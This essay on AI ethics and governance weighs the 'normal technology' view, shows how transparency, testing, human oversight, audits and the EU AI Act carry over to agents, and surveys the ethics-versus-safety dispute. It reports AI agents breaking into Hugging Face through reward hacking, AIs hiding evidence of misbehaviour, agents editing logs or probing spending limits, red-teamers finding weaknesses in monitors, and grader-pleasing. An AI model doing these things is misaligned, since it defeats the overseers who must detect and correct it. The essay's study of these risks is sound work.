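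A bolder approach is to look for assumptions in current moral and political theories that transformative AI would make false. Most of these theories assume that persons have roughly similar abilities and depend on one another. Software persons that could copy and merge themselves would not fit these assumptions, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's cases about uploads suggest. This approach produces a useful list of revisions that philosophers may have to make, but it won't determine what designers should build.

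The most ambitious approach is to work out an ethics or political theory for a world that already has transformative AI. Lazar has more confidence in an account of how society would reach that world than in a picture of society ten years afterwards. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument of roughly the first kind, since it describes a chain of steps that a critic can test one by one.

### AI as normal technology

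Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone needs to look so far ahead. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in the same month as Lazar's essay, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but remained tools. They think people can keep control of AI too, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea.

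Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on how long an invention takes to change anything. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with an example from law. Somebody creates a better language model, somebody else turns it into a tool for legal research, and then law firms have to be persuaded to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades in most fields. According to Prospect, two of their reasons are that hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis often fail in real use, and that self-driving cars have taken much longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations.

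If change is that slow, institutions can adapt as they go. Governments should therefore concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but they see no use in looking beyond it. They write that when the Industrial Revolution began, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

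They disagree with Lazar more sharply about what can be predicted within the horizon. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that technical progress is easier to foresee than its social effects. Its example is a 2021 essay in which the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo was "eerily accurate" about the technology but, as he later conceded, mostly wrong about its effects on society. Few people expected flattery from chatbots to contribute to delusions in some users, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections didn't happen.

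This is a problem for Lazar, whose method concentrates on a capability's social effects and sets aside when it will arrive. Lazar can reply that one can list hazards without predicting which will happen. But nobody designs a safeguard against a hazard that isn't on the list. Resilience is useful against unlisted hazards, so the two approaches are more compatible than the disagreements between them suggest.

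The weakest part of the normal-technology view is its claim that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The incident is only one case and did limited damage, but it shows that some harms can occur without the slow adoption by institutions, such as law firms and hospitals, that delays AI's benefits. Criminals can also use AI without institutional approval.

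Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. They add that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience may be forced into harsher measures later. Defences take time to build, so even on their view governments need to act in advance.

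Other critics dislike the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a future where company heads leave most big decisions to AI, which most people would not call normal. Narayanan and Kapoor have partly conceded this, writing that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though this has no bearing on whether it is right.

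Their emphasis has since changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan announce a research organisation, STABL. They describe advanced AI as transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say that adapting to it will require "dramatic institutional change". They also plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. They still hold that people and organisations set the pace of social change, but both sides of the dispute now expect a transformation and disagree about its speed.

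### Lazar's two questions in December 2026

Lazar asks readers whether transformative AI will come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will look much as it does now when it arrives. Anyone who answers yes to both should think that ethicists can already do useful work on it. The answers depend partly on when transformative AI will arrive, and forecasters disagree about that more than ever.

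In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (2026), thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

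In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Much of this disagreement is about what we can infer from AI's progress in mathematics. Patel changed position largely because that progress had been so fast. But a computer can check a proof, so a model can get immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks like that and open-ended ones, where success is a matter of judgment. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Patel's dates look plausible if AI research is mostly work a computer can check, but Erdil's look better if it depends mainly on judgment.

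An early date seems to support answering yes to both of Lazar's questions, since neither AI nor society has much time to change before 2030. But this depends on research continuing at its present speed, and Patel's forecast is early because it is based on AI speeding up AI research. It took seven years to get from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-6 Astra. If AI made research five times as fast, the same amount of progress would take about 17 months, and the systems of 2030 could be very unlike those of 2026.

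Studying existing AI can guide the design of future AI only if the two are also alike in ways that matter ethically. Lazar argues that transformative AI will probably be as close to existing systems as R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is to GPT-2. The two models have similar architectures, but GPT-2 did little more than continue text, so an ethicist who studied it closely would have learned little about agents that break into other companies' computers.

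*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described reward hacking in 2016, three years before GPT-2, and OpenAI has traced the July break-in partly to that fault. The warning was correct because developers still train systems by rewarding a measurable score, although almost everything else about the systems has changed. This is an earlier and better example of anticipation than Lazar's, but it is also discouraging, because the agents still attacked Hugging Face even though the warning was ten years old and well known.

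The second question looks easier for 2030 than for 2040. Most of today's courts, parliaments and large companies will probably still exist in four years, but even AI that spreads slowly could change them in fourteen. The world can also change suddenly. At the start of December, US security agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption, after AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Mowshowitz reports these appeals in *AI #197* (2026) and concludes that AI will gain capabilities nobody considered in advance, and that anyone with a fixed list of what it will do "is reasoning from a bad premise".

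The new encryption is also the strongest evidence that people can prepare for technology that doesn't exist. Cryptographers had spent years developing it in case someone built a quantum computer powerful enough to break the old kind. Nobody had built one, and the actual threat came from somewhere else, but Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses don't affect the new standards. Lazar hopes that ethicists can produce similar procedures that people could adapt at short notice. But the cryptographers had the advantage of being able to prove what a quantum computer could do, and nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence.

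Even Erdil's forecast leaves little time. Someone who accepts the 20% figure and wants at least an 80% chance of being ready in time has to be ready by the start of 2029, just over two years from now. New York City's law on hiring software, a much simpler subject, was still poorly enforced after two years.

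## Which present-day safeguards still work on more capable systems

Companies and regulators already explain decisions, test products, put people in charge of them and sometimes let outsiders check them. If AI that outperforms people in most fields may arrive within a few years, much of the protection against it will have to come from these practices. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh gave a general reason to expect such work to carry over to more capable systems. They thought it was a mistake to see privacy and bias as disconnected from the problems of superhuman AI, because the research directions, policies and collaborations people choose now could significantly affect what happens later.

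### How present work could affect later AI

Some of the connections are technical. A researcher who learns how to find the inputs that drive a loan score, or how to make a luggage scanner hard to fool, is working on an early version of a problem that more capable systems also pose. Others are institutional. A regulator that has learned to get data from a reluctant bank can use the same staff and habits with an AI developer. The first laws on AI also settle who is responsible and what counts as an adequate test, and later legislators often copy them. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh think that people who work on present problems can, in turn, use the forecasts and contingency plans of people who worry about superintelligence.

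Precedents can also be bad, however. A city that copied New York's hiring law would adopt a rule whose scope depends on how employers describe their own decisions. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) similarly warns that near-term issues can lock in unhelpful ways of thinking about AI and leave society more vulnerable to later dangers. It also records an opposing view, less plausible now than in 2021, that advanced AI is so remote that the rules will have changed beyond recognition by the time it arrives.

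A solution to one problem may not work on another, even if the two are connected. The Future of Life Institute (2018) republished an essay that called for more work on current systems "while keeping scalability to more advanced future systems in mind". The second half of that advice is harder to follow, because a safeguard can work very well on a loan model for reasons that don't apply to an agent.

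### How much safety research concerns ordinary systems

The technical connection is the easiest to check because researchers publish their work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews mostly peer-reviewed papers to find which risks AI safety research addresses. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 papers and kept 383 after reading.

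Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the AI safety papers they reviewed into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its training data contains wrong labels or its input is slightly corrupted. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including networks whose workings nobody can follow. The smallest was "undesirable behavior", which included agents that tamper with their own reward and the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is continuous with older safety engineering, as in aviation or nuclear power, and that treating it as a field about extinction drives away people who could contribute.

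The review shows that plenty of safety research concerns ordinary systems, but its search may have skewed the proportions. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so searching for it was bound to bring in many papers about noisy data. The search also left out online forums and most work published without peer review, where much of the research on advanced AI appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions and that their search ended on November 1, 2023, before developers had released most of the agents that now cause concern.

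Their review also found that papers that tested algorithms often offered no guarantee that the algorithms would work elsewhere. About 10% of the papers reviewed proved something about an algorithm, but many of those didn't test it. A method that has been tested only on current systems, without a proof that it works more generally, may fail on more capable ones.

### Transparency

For a loan model, transparency means that a refused applicant can find out what counted against them. This is fairly easy even if the model's formula is complicated, because an auditor can change one input, run the model again and see how the score changes. Repeating the test gives the same result every time.

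The office agent might refuse the same applicant after reading 30 e-mails and opening six spreadsheets, with each step depending on what it found in the last one. If the auditor changes an input, the agent may take entirely different steps. The auditor therefore has to rely on records of what the agent did, the reasoning it wrote as it worked, and perhaps measurements of activity inside the network.

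Reading a model's written reasoning has proved very useful. Investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face could describe the agents' motives because the agents had written them down, a record that loan models don't leave. But the method works only while the writing reflects what the model is doing. In March 2025, METR argued for keeping AI reasoning readable and faithful. By October 2026, it was warning that AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems.

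If a bank uses an AI agent that can edit files, it has to keep the agent's log somewhere the agent can't reach, because the agent might be able to edit the log. This requirement is new because a loan model can't alter the bank's files.

Measurements of a model's internal activity don't depend on what the model writes, so they are attractive as a second source of evidence, but they are less mature. A correction that researchers derived from one misaligned version of a model made another version worse, so a bank could not yet buy such a tool and expect it to work on every agent.

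### Testing before release

A bank can test a loan model on past applicants before using it. The test is informative because next month's applicants will mostly resemble last month's, and because the model does nothing until the bank switches it on.

Neither condition holds for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Its users will give it tasks that nobody tested, and its developer may have used it internally for months before release. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them just before release is not enough to manage their risks.

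The Hugging Face attack shows a limit of pre-release testing. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, about two weeks before that model took part in the attack. But most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so even perfect pre-release testing of OpenAI's products would not have covered it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that outsiders need access much earlier in development. It gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. A misaligned model could do serious damage while its developer is using it internally, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs.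 And a test is less informative when a model recognises it as a test and behaves differently as a result.

Apollo Research hoped to become such an evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument still seems sound, at least as a reason for earlier testing. But the final test is still useful. A company that tests during training also needs to know whether its last round of changes broke something, and someone who wants to use the model for a particular purpose, as the bank does, can only test the version on sale.

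Testing of a general system has to be ongoing and cover training, internal use and the monitoring software as well as the finished model. This is consistent with practice-focused ethics, under which a bank should already repeat its measurements after changing a loan model. The developer of a general system, however, has to start testing before there are any customers to protect.

### Human oversight

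A loan officer who reviews a model's refusal can read the file the model used and reach a judgment in perhaps ten minutes. Officers may be reluctant to overrule the model, but they can at least notice a mistake.

An agent makes far more decisions than people can review, so developers put another AI in between. A monitor reads the agent's actions and passes suspicious ones to a person. How much work this leaves depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and the monitor flags 90% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. The reviewers receive

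$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 999{,}990 \approx 10{,}009$$

actions a day, and only nine are dangerous. At two minutes each, that is about 334 hours of reading, or a full day's work for 42 people. They would have to stay alert through roughly 1,100 false alarms for each real one, and one dangerous action a day would never reach them. If the company cuts false alarms to 0.1%, four or five people can do the reading, but a monitor that flags less will often miss more.

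In preliminary experiments after the July attack, OpenAI found that a monitor would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But testers have found weaknesses in such monitors when they set out to defeat them. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In another exercise, which METR described in October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found several. These results do not show that monitoring fails in normal use, because the testers were looking for weaknesses and had time to find them. But a capable agent might look for them too, and if it ran in thousands of copies, it would have more time than the testers did.

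Review is also difficult when the reviewer can see exactly what the agent proposes to do but can't tell whether it is a good idea. Anyone at the bank can judge whether the agent should pay a florist $40,000, but very few people could judge a plan to restructure the bank's debts, and none of the reviewers could if the agent became much better at finance than they are. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that no person can follow, so people can still rely on it. No such checker exists for debt restructuring, or for most of the decisions that people would want to supervise.

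Training makes this more serious. Developers reward a model when a grader, human or automated, approves of its output. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for as this kind of training went on. If a grader can't distinguish good financial advice from advice that only looks good, the model may learn to produce the second kind, and adding reviewers with the same limits wouldn't help.

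Human oversight still partly works on more capable systems. People can still decide which actions an agent may take, who can stop it and when it has to ask. They can approve individual actions only if they understand them or can reliably check the result.

### Outside audit

The audit of the bank's loan model needed the bank's records, a ratio and somebody with the power to demand a correction. An auditor of a frontier developer also needs to examine unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems, and to interview staff. The developer considers most of this evidence secret.

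In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave an auditor, METR, some of this access by opening their most capable internal models to it. This was for the pilot study in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that misaligned agents inside the companies would cause harm. METR also reviews reports that Anthropic publishes about its own risks. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February report and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

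#### Auditors inside the building

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong, as well as independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

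Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto a METR report but can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

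In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors with separate jobs. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training with rewards). Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help monitor and debug training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of whether the company's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

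The terms for Apollo Research are the easiest to compare with Anthropic's terms for METR:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether anyone would notice |
| Access | Laptops, offices and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
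| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Freely with pre-approved staff; OpenAI has to join in before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | Allowed | Allowed |

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. This rule protects readers from rumors, but it gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

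Critics quickly compared the programme with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and its acting voluntarily, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own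 researchers.

The criticism about scope matters most for general systems. A narrow scope is fine for a loan audit, where people know roughly what could go wrong. But before July, few people would have asked an auditor to check whether isolated agents could send each other messages. An auditor who is free to explore and talk to people has some chance of finding such a problem, while one limited to four fixed questions will mostly just answer them.

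#### What the public gets to see

Redactions also limit the value of a published audit. On November 5 METR released two documents about how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. The public would not have known about this disagreement without METR.

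According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was at least able to list what it had to leave out. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For that assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. The categories in the October announcement are narrower, so later reports may be fuller.

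Anthropic's reason may be good. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But outsiders can't check METR's conclusion the way anyone with the bank's approval figures can recompute the ratio of 0.70 and catch an auditor's mistake. METR also says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust its judgment as well as its honesty.

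Deep access would also make an auditor a much more attractive target for attackers, because it would have a developer's secrets on its laptops. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and attackers later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The working conditions are similar, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. METR and Apollo Research work at the developers by agreement, and a company that disliked their reports could decline to renew it. By contrast, New York City requires audits by law but leaves auditors with poor data. A good system for frontier models would need both the access Anthropic has offered and a legal right to it.

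### The EU AI Act: duties by use and by model

The European Union's AI Act combines safeguards that depend on what people use a system for with safeguards that depend on the underlying model, whatever its use.

The use-based duties apply to systems the Act classes as "high-risk". These include systems that score people's creditworthiness or rank job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. There is no minimum size, so a small loan model can qualify. Its provider has to manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and make sure a person can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. The provider of a loan model can check its own compliance, so the Act doesn't require an outside audit like the one that found the gap between the bank's two groups.

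The model-based duties apply to general-purpose models. Developers must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model with "systemic risk" brings further duties: to test it, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce large-scale risks, to report serious incidents and to guard against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for the number of operations $C$ is

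$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion values and 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and falls just below the line. With 17 trillion fragments it would be just above. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

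Training computation is easy to measure, but it is a rough guide to danger. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when testers changed the software around the model. This added no training computation, so anyone who judges the model by that measure will miss the improvement.

The two sets of duties also start at different times. The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

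Suppose a European bank uses both the loan model and the office agent. The loan model might take a few billion operations to train. The threshold is more than a thousand trillion times higher, so the model-based duties will never apply to the loan model. Without the use-based duties, almost nothing in the Act would cover the group of applicants with an approval rate of 42%. This is roughly the situation until December 2027, although other laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

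The agent's tasks, reading e-mail and paying invoices, are not on the Act's high-risk list. If the Act had only use-based duties, nobody would have to check whether the agent looks for ways around its spending limit. The developer does have to assess risks of loss of control if the model is classed as posing systemic risk. But the developer has never seen the bank's customers and would not discover that the agent treats southern addresses worse.

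If the bank has the agent rank loan applicants, both sets of duties apply once the high-risk duties begin. The bank may then count as the provider of a high-risk system, because it gave a general tool a purpose listed as high-risk. To meet its duties, the bank will need information about the model that only the developer has, and the developer will need reports from banks to learn what its model does in lending. The two sets of duties are therefore more useful together than apart. The bank could also take on a provider's duties without any manager having decided to, if an employee pastes a few applications into the agent and asks for a ranking.

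Neither set deals well with what happened in July. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would probably have fallen outside both sets, even if OpenAI had run the test in Europe. The same gap led METR and Apollo Research to ask for earlier access. The Commission can now demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. That power is closer to a bank examiner's than anything METR has, but it covers only models on the market.

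### Safeguards sorted by what they depend on

Safeguards that limit what a system can do, or that oblige people to respond when something goes wrong, carry over best to more capable systems because they don't require anyone to understand the system fully. Safeguards that depend on inspecting the system need new methods. Approving a system's work case by case depends on a human who can recognise a good answer, so this will fail first in the fields where AI most exceeds human ability.

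| Safeguard | For the loan model | For a more capable system |
|---|---|---|
| **Carry over** | | |
| Limits on permitted actions | Hardly needed | More important, but they must hold against a system that looks for gaps |
| Incident reports and a duty to correct | Reopen wrongful refusals | Useful for any harm that people survive and can reverse |
| The auditor's right to publish | Anyone can check the figures | Needed even more, because secrecy hides much of the evidence |
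| **Need new methods** | | |
| Explanation | Change an input and run the model again | Protected logs, written reasoning and measurements inside the network |
| Testing before release | Past applicants | Tests throughout training and internal use, and attacks on the monitors |
| Outside audit | Approval records and a ratio | Auditors inside the company, with a legal right to be there |
| **Assume a human can judge the output** | | |
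| Approval or override of single decisions | A loan officer reads the file | Works for payments and letters, but not for plans that no reviewer understands |
| Human grading during training | Not used | May teach a model to please the grader |
| Human review of a monitor's warnings | Not used | Fails if false alarms swamp the reviewers or they can't recognise the danger |

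## Whether the two sets of problems compete for attention, and plans for joint work

A law requiring companies to report AI incidents could help a refused loan applicant, and it could also help a regulator find out that an AI agent had got around its limits. Since 2023, many people who want such a law for one of these reasons have treated those who want it for the other as rivals for attention, money and legislators' time, though the two groups might seem natural allies.

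### The complaint after the 2023 letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues report that it gained over 30,000 signatures. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Goudarzi (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the hundreds who signed it.

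Critics answered the first letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called it dangerous to become absorbed in "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the statement, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) similarly urged people to notice when science fiction is presented as science and to work on today's problems.

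The best-known version of the complaint is the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The journal's editors argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that the idea lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, while other communities have no say.

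Companies could profit from talk of extinction, and executives could crowd out everyone else at official meetings, even if the public had unlimited time for every AI problem. The charge that such talk is a "distraction" therefore covers at least two kinds of complaint, that present harms get too little attention and that some people gain money or influence from the fear of extinction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint about money into three questions: whether investment and hype rose, whether talk of extinction caused the rise, and whether the rise drew effort away from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investment and the investment then made people worry about extinction. It also finds that companies often talk about immediate harms, because those can damage their brands. This makes it less likely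 that companies use talk of extinction to distract from present harms, but it doesn't answer *Nature*'s complaint about who gets to speak.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) criticises the editorial on other grounds. The worse a possible disaster would be, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and Price doubts that the editors had the expertise to be so sure. This is a good reason to keep extinction on the agenda, but it doesn't determine how much attention it should get.

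### The complaint in the other direction

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the reverse complaint, that ethical discussion distracts from technical work. If nobody can make a powerful system reliably pursue any goal, a debate about whose goals it should pursue may be premature. Bristow and colleagues report a related fear among safety researchers, that repairing only the harms of present algorithms might be futile if a much larger disaster is coming. But technical and ethical work are hard to separate in practice. A developer who trains an office agent with rewards has to decide what to reward, and so decides whose interests the agent will serve.

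Few safety researchers seem to go as far as Yudkowsky. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) found that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected them from both sides. On the safety side, he found little beyond a snide remark by Yudkowsky in 2020 and a comparison by Hinton, who considers the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias. Hinton added that bias is happening now and needs urgent attention.

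Häggström admits to being mainly on the safety side, which might affect his view of the quarrel. The imbalance may also arise because people complain about the division of resources when they think they are losing. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers see the safety community as better organised, better at recruiting students and better at getting sympathetic people into influential jobs. Some safety researchers deny that they have more resources.

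### Presentists and futurists

The dispute predates ChatGPT. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) quotes a 2016 article in which Kate Crawford of Microsoft called the hand-wringing over superintelligence a distraction from sexism and racism in existing systems. Baum uses "presentists" for people who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists" for those who want it to go to AI that could radically transform the world.

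People join each faction for different reasons. Some futurists want to build a machine with human-level intelligence because it is the grand scientific goal of their field. Others believe that future lives matter as much as present ones, and became interested in AI because it could affect so many future lives. Most presentists are researchers who like working on systems they can test, and some fear they would lose their colleagues' respect if they speculated. A smaller number, like Crawford, are mainly concerned about harm to society.

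Baum observes that the second group of futurists sees advanced AI as competing for attention with nuclear war and global warming, and hardly at all with biased loan models. This complicates the idea that the two sets of AI problems compete with each other. If a donor who thinks this way lost interest in AI safety, the money might go to preventing pandemics rather than to auditing loan models.

### When one field grows

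Häggström points out that more attention to AI safety could either hurt AI ethics or help it. Suppose that the two fields together receive 100 units of attention, of which safety gets 20 and ethics 80. If the total is fixed and safety's part doubles to 40, ethics falls to 60. But people who read about extinction may become more interested in the effects of AI generally. If the total grows to 150 and safety takes 60, ethics gets 90, which is more than it had before. In general, the change in attention to ethics is

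$$\Delta E = \Delta P - \Delta S$$

where $P$ is the total and $S$ is safety's part. Ethics gains whenever the total grows by more than safety does.

In the second case, attention to ethics rises from 80 to 90 units, but its share falls from 80% to 60%. Someone who counts articles about bias will see progress, while someone who measures their share of all articles about AI will see them being crowded out. The two sides can therefore disagree about distraction even when both have their facts right.

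However, ChatGPT might have raised the total to 150 even if nobody had written an open letter. If ethics had kept its 80% share, it would then have received 120 units. On that assumption, ethics received 30 fewer units because of the letters, even though it ended up with more attention than it started with.

In the earliest test, a 2023 study described by Häggström, Grunewald tracked various measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the two letters appeared. Ethics made a substantial net gain over the rest of the year. This is decent evidence against the most pessimistic version of the complaint, that talk of extinction leaves ethics with less attention and fewer resources than it had before. The main problem with the test is that OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same spring, so we can't tell from the trend how ethics would have done without the letters.

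Roytburg and Miller found 510 conference papers on AI safety or ethics from 2020 and 1,871 from 2024, so the amount of published research, at least, is not fixed.

### What headlines do to readers

An experiment can control for news about ChatGPT, because all its participants have lived through it. In another study that Häggström summarises, Friedrich (2023) found that people who had first been exposed to AI safety concerns were more supportive of work on AI ethics. Häggström calls this evidence preliminary too.

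Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a much larger test, with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

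In all groups, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The distraction claim predicts that the same headlines would also lower concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect in an earlier study | Effect in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, adjusted P below 0.01 | +0.12, adjusted P = 0.22 |
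| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, adjusted P = 0.37 | +0.07, adjusted P = 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42, adjusted P = 0.051 | +0.11, adjusted P = 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if headlines had no effect.

Five of the six estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one is statistically clear. The sixth is a fall of 0.42 points in the rated impact of immediate harms, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so the result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42 points but compatible with a fall of up to about 0.18.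 Half of the participants in the earlier study were British and all of those in Study 3 were American, so the results may also differ because of a difference between the countries.

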